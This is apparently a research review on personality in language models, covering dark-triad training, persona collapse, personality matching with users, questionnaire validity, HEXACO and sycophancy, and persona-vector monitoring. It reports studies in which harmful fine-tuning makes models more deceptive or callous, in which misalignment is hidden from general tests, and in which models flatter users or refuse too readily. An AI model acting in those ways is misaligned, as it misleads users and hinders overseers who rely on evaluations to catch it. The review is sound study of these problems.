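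Models also differ in how susceptible they are. Two of the newest in the benchmark, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, changed very little overall, though Gemma still became more deceptive. Qwen's unusual design may have limited what the adapter could change. Good results on general questions also don't guarantee that a model is aligned. According to research summarised in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), diluting harmful data or following it with harmless training can hide misalignment from general tests, while the model still shows it on prompts that resemble the harmful data.

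Lulla and colleagues could test the rival explanation by giving their questionnaires and dilemmas to models trained on insecure code or bad medical advice. If those models also scored highest on Machiavellianism, the dark triad training would look like another case of emergent misalignment. If each kind of data produced a different profile, human traits would be a more plausible explanation for the results.

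### Can a model exploit people without lying to them?

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, looked for separate parts of the dark triad inside Llama 3.3 70B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features that people can try to label. They strengthened three of these features while the model answered, rather than training it. These were labeled manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences.

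The model's average score on 12 short workplace and social situations, each scored from 1 to 5, rose from 1.38 to 2.15. It became more willing to take credit for a team's work or report a colleague's error for its own advantage, but its scores stayed at the minimum of 1 on the two situations about deception, one of which involved hiding a car's defect from a buyer. Its callousness score rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its score for recognising emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50.

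Berg and Lulla also report no change in the lying task, but that result is almost useless as evidence because the model gave the same answers in every condition, even when prompted to be deeply Machiavellian. When the researchers swapped the payoffs, it still recommended the same option, so its answer didn't depend on who would gain. The two deception situations are better evidence. Under the Machiavellian prompt, the average for all 12 situations was 4.83, which is possible only if these two averaged at least 4. The model's answers to them could therefore show deception, but strengthening the three features didn't produce any. Still, two situations are limited evidence that exploitation and deception depend on separate mechanisms.

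Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have protected this model especially well against deception, but the benchmark results count against that. After harmful fine-tuning, the same Llama model's deception rate rose from about 46 to 70 percent on average, its largest change relative to how much each behavior's rate could change. The three features may not be the ones that matter for lying. The benchmark results do support the idea that deception varies partly independently, though the judge models' ratings matched a human rater's less closely on deception than on most other behaviors.

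In the dilemmas, strengthening the three features raised acceptance of pointless harm from 20 to 48 percent, but weakening them also raised it, to 40 percent. Some of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the model at all, and not specifically from strengthening these features. A different set of features, which the researchers had found by searching for labels such as "narcissistic", raised the Short Dark Triad score from 2.56 to 2.96 but did not change the model's responses to the 12 situations.

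### A darker character or a less stable one

Both explanations so far assume that a harmful model has one or more characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep any character consistent. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model then completed a 30-item questionnaire about moral values in the roles of 100 people, such as a senior guide to Himalayan plants, answering every question ten times in each role.

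The harmful training made the answers more extreme. GPT-4o chose one end of the scale 19 percent of the time before training, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. On the Big Five Inventory, training on insecure code raised its share of extreme answers from 30 to 60 percent, and secure code had no such effect.

The same character also gave less consistent answers. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as 1 divided by the typical spread of repeated answers. On average, it fell by 75 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code (about four times the spread) and by 60 percent after secure code (about two and a half times the spread), so most of the loss came from fine-tuning itself. But large swings were much more common after insecure code in GPT-4o, where repeated answers differed by at least four points on the six-point scale in 109 of 3,000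 cases, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

A general loss of ability doesn't seem to be the cause. None of the four models did detectably worse on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no errors on a simple task with the same answer format. The models also answered differently from models playing villains. When Costa and Vicente had three of the original models play cruel or corrupt characters, they rated care and fairness low in those roles. The models trained on insecure code kept these ratings high and raised most of the others as well.

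A model trained toward a dark trait can look as if it has a strong personality because it answers in extremes. Lulla and colleagues trained their models only on the most extreme answers. The Machiavellian versions scored higher on Machiavellianism than the originals, but their scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.75 instead of 0.29. The standard deviation mixes differences between the seven models with differences between repeated runs, so we can't tell from it whether each model became less consistent. Reporting the spread for each model separately would help to distinguish a stable dark character from an erratic one.

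## Should an assistant's personality match its user's?

Few people want a Machiavellian assistant, but it is harder to say how outgoing or orderly an assistant should be. A chatty assistant may please some users and tire others, so some researchers propose fitting the personality to each user. This can mean training the model to answer as the user would, which helps if it has to predict the user's choices or act on the user's behalf. It can also mean giving the model a manner that suits the user, which may be nothing like the user's own. For example, a nervous traveller may want an assistant that leaves plenty of time between flights, but probably doesn't want the assistant to be nervous too.

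### Answering as the user would

In *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024) aim to make a model mirror one person's behavior, thinking and decisions. They compiled the answers of 307,313 volunteers who had taken the IPIP-NEO personality questionnaire online. For testing, they sorted the volunteers into 300 groups with similar answers and picked the most typical member of each, so the test leaves out people with unusual profiles. The model learns from a person's answers to the 120-item version and then has to reproduce that person's answers to the 300-item version.

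Their method, Personality Activation Search (PAS), is a form of activation steering with separate settings for each person. The model reads statements from the questionnaire, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", while the researchers record the activity of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. For each head, a small classifier learns a direction that separates the two cases. The researchers keep the heads whose classifiers do best on examples held back from training, and adjust those heads while the model answers:

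new head output = head output + α × direction

For each person, the method searches for the strength α, between 0 and 10, that brings the model's answers closest to that person's. It stores only about 1,000 numbers per person.

The table shows how far the model's answers were from the person's on average, in points on the five-point scale.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
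| PAS | 0.88 | 0.95 | not tested |
| Prompt listing the person's answers | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| Prompt describing the person | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| DPO | 1.49 | 1.44 | not tested |

If people used the five answers equally often, a model that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 points on average, so DPO probably did worse than no personalization. Zhu and colleagues trained the DPO model to prefer each answer over its opposite and left out neutral answers, which may have pushed it toward extremes. GPT-4o matched PAS with only a list of the person's answers in its prompt. The longer questionnaire contains all 120 items of the shorter one. Unless the researchers removed those items, as they did for a later writing test, 40 percent of the test repeated items the model had already been given.

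Zhu and colleagues then ask whether an assistant that shares its user's values is a good assistant, and answer "Certainly." They base this on a test in which people compared the original Llama-3-70B's replies to 300 general questions with those of a version steered toward their own questionnaire answers. Participants preferred the steered version 38 percent of the time, saw no difference 31 percent of the time, and preferred the original the remaining 31 percent. If there was one judgment per question, the steered version won 114 to 93, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. A version steered toward the opposite answers did worse, but most people describe themselves as fairly kind and reliable, so the reversed model may have been unpleasant for anyone.

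### Predicting choices and preferences

In *Decoding the Human Factor*, Yellin, Ezra and colleagues (2026) trained a "Large Behavioral Model", a version of Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how a particular person would respond to dilemmas about trust, conflict and risk. Volunteers filled in psychological questionnaires in an app and answered multiple-choice questions about some of 55 scenarios. Some scenarios came from their own lives and others were hypothetical, so the data are self-reported choices rather than observed behavior.

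When the model was given the Big Five scores, fine-tuning raised its accuracy on new scenarios from 0.42 to 0.48. Both figures overstate how good the model was, because some answers were much more common than others and a model can do fairly well by favoring them. Balanced accuracy, which gives every answer equal weight, rose from 0.24 to 0.31, compared with about 0.20 for guessing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without this training, did about as well as the fine-tuned model.

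With 20 traits instead of five, the fine-tuned model reached 0.62, while Claude and the original Llama hardly improved. Yellin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning lets a model use detailed profiles in a way that prompting doesn't. But their test used new scenarios with the same people as the training data. A list of 20 scores with an age and sex is close to unique, so the model could have learned that a particular person usually picks the cautious option without learning how traits lead to choices. Testing the model on people absent from the training data would separate the two explanations.

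In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied preferences that a user has never stated. Suppose someone likes new experiences, finds parties draining and avoids small talk, but once mentioned a rooftop party. A system that searches past chats by topic might suggest another party. A system that recognises the person's introversion might suggest trying something new alone or with a few close friends.

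The researchers had language models write 1,200 preferences, each with a four-option question. With no information about the user, a model chose the intended option 25.75 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Giving it five of the user's preferences, reflecting a mixture of traits, raised this only to 29.25 percent. Giving it five preferences on other subjects that reflected the same trait as the question raised it to 63 percent. In practice, nobody labels a user's remarks by trait. When the system had to find useful preferences in an unlabelled history, accuracy was 30 percent with an ordinary search and 43 percent with a search trained to match by personality.

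Traits were bound to help on this dataset because the researchers built both the preferences and the correct answers around them. An older benchmark, which other researchers wrote without personality in mind, is a better test. The score there was 82.5 percent when the preferences shared a trait and 67.5 percent when they were mixed. This is a useful gain, but the users in that benchmark are also invented.

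Knowing a user's personality can help an assistant even if it doesn't copy that personality. Zhao and colleagues treat a conscientious user as someone who wants structure, but an anxious user as someone who wants reassurance rather than more anxiety. In their example, the anxious traveller prefers a three-hour layover and the calm one prefers 45 minutes.

### Experiments with real users

*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on pairing. In it, 1,258 people each spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank with GPT-4o, which could chat, edit the text and choose images. The researchers randomly assigned the AI a high or low level of each Big Five trait and used a prompt to set it. A separate group of 1,168 people rated the 7,266 finished ads.

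Three pairings lowered the ratings most: extraverted people with a conscientious AI (by 0.39 standard deviations), conscientious people with an agreeable AI (0.29) and neurotic people with a conscientious AI (0.26). These figures compare people at opposite ends of the personality scale, so the differences between typical users would be smaller. Extraverts wrote better text with an extraverted AI, and conscientious people with a conscientious one. But open people also wrote better text with a conscientious AI, so neither matching the user's personality nor complementing it works as a general rule. None of the 25 pairings had a statistically clear effect on how people rated the teamwork.

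The experiment tested less than the paper's title suggests. Ju and Aral assigned personalities at random and did not test whether choosing them by a rule would help new users. They acknowledge that the results were hard to predict and may not apply to other tasks or models. They also ran 1,152 of the ads on X and estimate that the worst pairing would change the click rate by about 2.7 percent. This figure is a projection, not a measured effect of pairing. They multiplied the 0.39 drop in overall quality by the 7 percent rise in clicks associated with better text. Both researchers cofounded a company that sells AI personalization.

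*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) found no benefit from matching extraversion. In the experiment, 1,000 people in the UK spent up to five minutes discussing a proposal on a topic such as space exploration with GPT-5, which was prompted to be extraverted or introverted and to be for or against the proposal. Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted model about equally, but introverts rated the introverted model lower than extraverts did. For the introverted model, the user's extraversion correlated with ratings of competence (0.18), trust (0.19) and satisfaction (0.24). These correlations would be negative if people preferred a model like themselves. The researchers suggest that introverts find it hard to keep a conversation going when the model doesn't take the lead.

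A smaller study found only weak evidence for matching. Rahman and Desai (2025), in *Vibe Check*, had 150 Americans plan a day in New York with an agent that was low, medium or high on all five traits, counting emotional stability in place of neuroticism. Users gave better ratings to agents whose profiles were closer to their own, with correlations from 0.23 for anthropomorphism to 0.30 for likeability. But the medium agent was both the most popular and the closest to most users, so users may simply have liked a moderate agent. Once the researchers accounted for which agent each person had used, similarity explained at most another 2.5 percent of the variation in any rating, and only the result for trust was statistically significant, narrowly.

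*Words or Deeds?* (2026) measured behavior instead of ratings and found that people cooperated more with agents that expressed a trait on which they themselves scored high. Cooperation rose by 3.0 percentage points per standard deviation, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 6.0. Participants' tendency to keep their word didn't change. Language models asked to predict the users' decisions did not predict this effect, and giving them the users' personality scores closed only part of the gap. In the hiring negotiations of *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), personality dominated the results with simulated users, while the AI's own attributes mattered more with real users. A developer who tests matching on simulated users could therefore get the wrong answer.

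A good default personality may matter much more than one that matches the user's. Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trait-based Personality Simulation in Conversational LLM Agents*, tested a French customer-service chatbot on people without matching its personality to theirs. A calm, agreeable, outgoing version scored 4.64 out of 5 for user experience, a moderate version 4.52, and one with the opposite traits to the first 2.35. Avoiding the unpleasant personality raised the score by more than two points, while making the moderate one more pronounced added only 0.12.

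### Flattery and persuasion

People like a model that agrees with them. In Eder and colleagues' experiment, sharing the user's opinion was linked to higher trust, as expected, and this link was about three times as strong as the one between sharing the user's personality and trust. If a company adjusts an assistant to whatever each user rates highly, the assistant may end up copying the user's opinions more than their manner. Zhu and colleagues warn that close alignment with a user's values could create an echo chamber, and that someone could commit fraud with a model that imitates a particular person.

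Flattery can also make the work worse. In the chats from their three worst pairings, Ju and Aral found that the AI questioned its partner slightly less and followed directions slightly more than when the same trait was low. The differences were small, and a language model labelled the chats, but these differences could plausibly explain why a pleasant partner might produce poorer ads.

Researchers also worry that matching a model's personality to its user's would make it more persuasive, a concern that St John's College raises about chatbot personalities in general. Eder and colleagues cite a study in which political ads written to suit the reader's personality were more persuasive, though the effects were small. In another study they cite, GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had the other person's demographic details. In their own experiment, however, the extraverted and introverted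 models changed people's opinions by almost the same amount, and matching the model's personality to the participant's made no detectable difference. Participants found the model that agreed with them more persuasive, yet changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. Users' impressions are therefore a poor way to check whether an assistant is influencing them. The experiment used a single chat of a few minutes, so it can't show what months of contact would do.

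### Could a matched assistant entrench a trait?

*AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether an assistant changes how users see themselves. In the study, 92 people rated themselves on 20 traits, chatted with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes and rated themselves again. GPT-4o rated itself on the same traits. After the chat, people's self-ratings were closer to the model's, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.51). The shift was clear among people who discussed personal subjects, such as what they would do if money were no object, but not among those who discussed subjects such as why cats are popular online.

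The shift was consistent but tiny, averaging about 1.3 points per trait on a scale of 0 to 100. The experiment had no control group that skipped the chat, and it didn't follow participants afterward. A pleasant talk about oneself might also briefly lead people to rate themselves more favorably, whatever the model's personality. This would look like alignment if the model rated itself favorably too.

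If the effect is real and lasts, it is a reason not to match an anxious user with an anxious assistant. A calm assistant might lead the user to see themselves as slightly calmer, while an anxious one would not. None of these experiments tested this, so the idea that matching entrenches neuroticism remains a reasonable guess. The same study also found that people's self-ratings became more alike after they talked to the same model, which is a possible reason not to give everyone the same default personality.

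### Inferring personality without asking

To match a user's personality, a system has to know the user's traits, which it may be able to infer without asking. Lubag (2024), in *Understanding ourselves through AI*, reports on research in which chatbots inferred the personalities of over 1,000 students from text conversations. Estimates from social media posts are only weakly accurate, so a system that relied on similar estimates would often match people wrongly. Even weakly accurate guesses raise a privacy problem, because a company could store them, act on them or sell them. Users might also object more to a wrong profile than to a right one.

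In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), researchers showed people the profiles a chatbot called Day had built of them. One profile described a person who downplays personal struggles and whose wish to be caring sometimes leads to self-sacrifice. It included advice for the chatbot to challenge that pattern gently. One participant liked the design because it kept the conversation lively, another said it didn't matter, and a third decided that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation." A profile like this could help a supportive companion, but it would also show a salesperson which customers find it hard to refuse.

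Developers can avoid much of this by letting users choose. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people adjusted the chatbot's personality with sliders, which need no psychological profile and let an introvert ask for a talkative assistant. Over half described the chatbot as attuned to them, approachable and trustworthy. Some compared it to a close friend or a therapist, so giving users control doesn't remove the risk of attachment. A middle course is for the system to draft five personas from what the user disclosed before the chat and let the user pick one, as in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026).

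## Do human personality taxonomies suit AI assistants?

A slider marked "extraversion" adjusts an assistant using a concept that psychologists developed to describe people. The Big Five summarises how people differ, so it leaves out anything they have in common, however important. If every AI assistant refused to help build a bomb, a comparison of how they differ would not identify refusal as a trait. Everyday language also has few adjectives for willingness to be switched off, because people rarely face that decision.

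*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) points out that systems trained to predict text need not vary along the same five dimensions as people. How they vary may also depend on whether the comparison is between two companies' models, one model under two prompts, or one model before and after training.

### Factor structure and measurement invariance

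A questionnaire's factor structure describes which items' scores rise and fall together. A Big Five inventory should produce five groups of items, with "is talkative" in one and "is a reliable worker" in another.

Measurement invariance means that the items measure the same thing in the same way in two groups. A simple model of one answer is

answer = starting point + loading × trait level + noise

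If an item is invariant, respondents with the same trait level give the same answer on average, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a model writes as anxiously as an anxious person, but its developer has trained it to deny having feelings. It disagrees with "worries a lot", so its neuroticism score is too low. If only the item's starting point differs between models and people, a one-point rise still means the same in both, although their averages aren't comparable. If the loading (how strongly the trait affects the answer) differs too, a one-point rise doesn't mean the same in both.

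Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-2 questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 while each model played 100 characters. None of the models' answers formed the five clear groups found in people's answers, though GPT-4's came closest. The researchers also calculated a fit index, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual minimum. With one factor per trait, GPT-4 scored 0.78 and people scored 0.79, both below the minimum. When the researchers split each trait into its three facets, the fit rose to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4, whose answers lacked the finer structure that the questionnaire's designers had built in.

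Llama 2's answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, which would normally count as excellent, but they fitted the five-trait model very badly (0.32). A high alpha means that answers to different items are correlated, but it doesn't identify the cause of the correlation.

The characters may partly explain these results. One was a vegan who practises yoga, meditates and works in marketing, a description that gives little indication of how anxious or tidy the character is. If the characters hardly differed in a trait, a factor analysis would be unlikely to detect it. The models date from 2023, which may also have contributed. In their own exploratory analysis, Serapio-García and colleagues found more of the expected structure in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

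### What separates one model's score from another's?

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with 20,993 people on the 300-item IPIP-NEO. They split each respondent's answers into a trait and a response bias, which is a habit of choosing high or low numbers whatever the item. If F is the average answer to ordinary items and R the average answer to reverse-keyed items before reversal,

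trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

An extravert who averages 4 on the ordinary extraversion items and 2 on the reversed ones has a trait level of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait level of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. Bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, depending on the trait, but only 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones.

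Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models and found that differences between models accounted for just 3 percent of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits were so closely correlated (at least 0.92) that they amounted to one. The researchers also compared models before and after instruction training and found that it shifted scores toward socially desirable traits. Most developers want a helpful, calm and friendly assistant, so it isn't surprising that their models score alike.

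Both studies are good reasons not to rank released models by their Big Five scores. They are weaker evidence about deliberate personality training, which can create much larger differences than exist between ordinary assistants. When Li and colleagues trained a 70B model toward high and low targets, its scores were close to opposite ends of the BFI. No plausible response bias would produce that result on a questionnaire with reversed items.

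Scores also depend on the order of the questions. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) shuffled two questionnaires 250 times. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, answers had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Rewriting the items to suit language models didn't help. Averaging several answers into one score reduces this variation. If nine answers vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. That is small compared with a two-point change from training, but large enough to change the ranking of models with nearly equal scores.

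### Evidence that the human traits carry over

Language models learn from human writing how people talk about traits and which traits go together. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models as Trait Descriptors* (2024) recovered dimensions resembling the Big Five from the probabilities that models give to personality adjectives, without using a questionnaire. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and had the models predict their answers on six others. The predictions reproduced the correlations found in people but exaggerated them. Models therefore learn that anxious people tend to be less confident, for example, but may apply this pattern too consistently.

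This is evidence of what models have learned about people. A model could predict an anxious person's answers perfectly even if the concept of anxiety did not apply to the model itself.

Some researchers report that personality traits affect models' abilities as they do people's, but the evidence is patchy. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found effects in the same direction as in humans in 14 of 19 comparisons. Openness and conscientiousness account for all 14, with seven matches in eight comparisons each, so the three comparisons for other traits must all have gone in the opposite direction.

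A developer can still use the Big Five to describe target personalities without assuming that models naturally differ on those five traits. "Slightly more extraverted" has roughly the same meaning whether a person is writing the training data, a model is generating it or a reader is judging the result, and each trait comes in degrees. This use requires readers to agree about the traits they see in the text, which researchers can check directly without a factor analysis of the model's questionnaire answers.

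### Looking for traits in what models do

If human traits fit poorly, researchers can look for how models differ from one another. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) found some individuality in ten models that rated words on qualities such as how strongly a word relates to each sense. On average, after the researchers separated out each model's general bias, 16.9 percent of the variation came from particular models' reactions to particular words.

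The questionnaire that Contreras gave to 25 models asks about habits of assistants, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes the five factors in the answers:

| Factor | A high scorer |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user, organises its answers, engages |
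| Deference | stays within the request and withholds judgment |
| Guardedness | is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests |
| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated |
| Verbosity | adds preambles, disclaimers and offers of more help |

Contreras concludes that these are distinct from the Big Five because no correlation with a BFI score survived correction for multiple tests. This is weak evidence, because with only 25 models even the largest correlation, 0.53, did not survive. But the list is closer to what a user notices in an assistant than a BFI item like "worries a lot".

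To check the self-reports, Contreras had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing on the same five factors. Their ratings agreed fairly well with judge models' ratings (0.51 on average) but hardly at all with the models' self-reports (0.09). Llama 4 Maverick scored as slightly less guarded than average on its self-report, but people rated it as far more guarded. The raters agreed most about guardedness, so the questionnaire missed a difference between models that people can see.

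*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores models on the choices they make. Its 3,200 scenarios cover 20 patterns of behavior, from organisation to financial risk, and both options in each scenario are sensible, so a model can't just pick the nicer one. Some scenarios place the model in the situation, some have it advise a user, and some give it a task to carry out. Each model's profile was very stable within one kind of scenario, but profiles from first-person scenarios and tasks correlated at only 0.63. A model that chooses to plan a trip carefully in a first-person scenario may therefore be less careful when given the planning as a task. The 20 patterns still come from human questionnaires, so the study improves how human categories are measured in models but doesn't yet establish which categories are needed to describe them.

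### Why engineers still use the MBTI

The MBTI's cut-offs are a problem even in people, because most score near the middle, where a small error changes the type. If each letter had an 85 percent chance of staying the same on a second test, all four would stay the same only 52 percent of the time (0.85⁴). The MBTI also has no scale for anxiety or emotional stability, which matters to anyone who wants a calm assistant.

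It can take little to change a model's MBTI type. In *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?*, Pan and Zeng (2023) gave the early model Bloom a 93-question MBTI test before and after further training on questions and answers, and its type changed.

| Preference | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion–introversion | 8–13 | 9–12 |
| Sensing–intuition | 14–12 | 13–13 |
| Thinking–feeling | 13–11 | 12–12 |
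| Judging–perceiving | 12–10 | 11–11 |

Each score moved by one answer, which left three preferences tied. The scoring rule settled every tie in favor of the second letter of each pair, so Bloom went from ISTJ to INFP. Its continuous scores would have barely changed.

Pan and Zeng call the MBTI pseudo-science but keep it as a "rough indicator". The MBTI is convenient for engineers because it gives four simple labels, each with an opposite to use in preference training. Data are also plentiful. PANDORA has far more users with an MBTI type than with Big Five scores, and Machine Mindset offers ready-made pairs. Many users also know their own type, which helps a company that sells characters.

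Engineers can keep the familiar names of personality traits without the hard boundaries between types. *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with eight weighted tendencies from Jung's theory, such as extraverted thinking. The dominant tendency starts with a weight above 0.30, a supporting one has between 0.06 and 0.30, and the other six have at most 0.06 each. The weights can shift with the situation. The researchers still evaluate the result with MBTI questionnaires, which reintroduce the cut-offs between types.

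### Kindness, flattery and honesty-humility

Someone choosing a profile for an assistant would probably ask for high agreeableness, but agreeableness ratings may not distinguish kindness from sycophancy. Suppose a user plans to resign on Friday and open a café, and shares a budget that shows a profit but leaves out the rent. A kind assistant would gently point out the mistake, while a sycophantic one would praise the plan. Both replies are warm and cooperative, so a reader rating only agreeableness could score them equally.

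The HEXACO model separates them better. It has six traits, and the one missing from the Big Five is honesty-humility, which kept appearing when psychologists studied personality words in several languages. Its facets are sincerity, fairness, modesty and greed avoidance. According to the definitions that Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) reprint in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, people with very low scores flatter others to get what they want, while agreeable people forgive, compromise and keep their temper. The two traits allow four kinds of reply to the user with the café:

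| | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| High honesty-humility | "You've put real care into this. The budget leaves out rent, though. Could we redo it before Friday?" | "You forgot the rent. This loses money." |
| Low honesty-humility | "What a brilliant plan! You'll be a huge success." | "This is amateur work. You'd be lost without me." |

Longer Big Five inventories partly cover honesty. The IPIP-NEO includes morality and modesty among its six facets of agreeableness, but the overall score averages them with the others. A model that scores 5 on four facets and 2 on morality and modesty gets an agreeableness score of 4, the same as a model that scores 4 on all six. Anyone using the Big Five for an assistant should therefore at least set and report facet scores.

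Some evidence suggests that language models also separate honesty from agreeableness. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) repeated the research behind HEXACO with simulated people. In a ten-factor analysis, words such as "sly" and "deceptive" formed the first factor, and words such as "abrasive" and "harsh" formed a separate one. Jain and colleagues found that the internal direction for sycophancy in small models was closest to the one for extraversion, not agreeableness. They consider this preliminary, and enthusiastic wording in both sets of examples could explain it. Still, it suggests that lowering agreeableness may not be the right way to reduce flattery.

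Honesty-humility was also designed for people. One of its items, quoted in *Measure what Matters* (2025), is "I would never accept a bribe, even if it were very large." An assistant has no use for a bribe, so it can agree without giving anything up. Users need more specific kinds of honesty from it, such as admitting that it doesn't know something or reporting that its code failed the tests.

Neither model of personality covers oversight or harmful requests well. An agreeable assistant might stop when its operator tells it to, which is desirable, but it might also help a user who asks for a way to stalk someone. Lowering its agreeableness could make it more likely to refuse the stalking request but less likely to stop when told. The right response depends on who is asking and for what, which a trait level doesn't specify.

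### Writing the behavior down

AI companies describe the behavior they want in more detail than a personality profile allows. Meyer and colleagues note that developers publish detailed specifications of their models' intended values and personality. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A specification can contain a conditional rule, such as "correct a mistake that affects the user's decision, even if the user will be disappointed." It can also rank rules to settle conflicts between a user's request and an operator's instruction.

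A specification has no effect until a developer trains or prompts the model with it. In character training, the developer uses a written description of a character to shape the model's replies on many subjects, as Dhoot and colleagues did for risk aversion. This differs from trait training partly in how detailed the description can be. A line such as "I am risk-averse" is close to an item on a personality questionnaire, while a company's specification can run to many pages and include cases that no questionnaire covers.

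Persona vectors help developers check whether a model's character has changed. Tosato and colleagues describe work by Anthropic that found these vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy, and used them to monitor a model in use and predict unwanted changes from training. Activation steering adds such a direction to the activations, whereas here the developer measures how strongly the activations align with it. To calculate the score, the developer multiplies the activations by the direction, entry by entry, and adds the results. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (2, 1), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If further training changes the activations for the same prompt to (3, 2), the score rises to 3.4, which gives the developer a reason to read the model's replies.

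A direction's name can misdescribe its effect on the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B less organised using two directions, one derived from the reasons for a choice and the other from the final answers. Given six bags of groceries to deal with, the model left them unpacked under both directions. Its stated reason was that this felt "more spontaneous and flexible" under the first direction, and that it wasn't in the mood under the second. A monitor built on the second direction might therefore report disorganisation when the model had become apathetic. Across all 20 patterns, the two kinds of direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37.

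Developers can borrow the method of opposing pairs from research on trait fine-tuning. To train the rule about correcting mistakes, a developer could write two replies to the café owner that are equally warm and long, but only one of which mentions the rent. DPO would then reinforce the correction itself. If all the honest replies in the data were blunt, the model might learn bluntness instead, much as Liu and colleagues' Feeling models may have learned to ask questions.

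The developer could then train versions at several levels of warmth and count how often each one mentions the rent. The test conversations would name no trait and would include tasks as well as advice. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more factual errors, so warmth could well interfere with the rule. If the warmest version mentions the rent less often, the developer can reduce the warmth or add more pairs in which a warm reply brings bad news.
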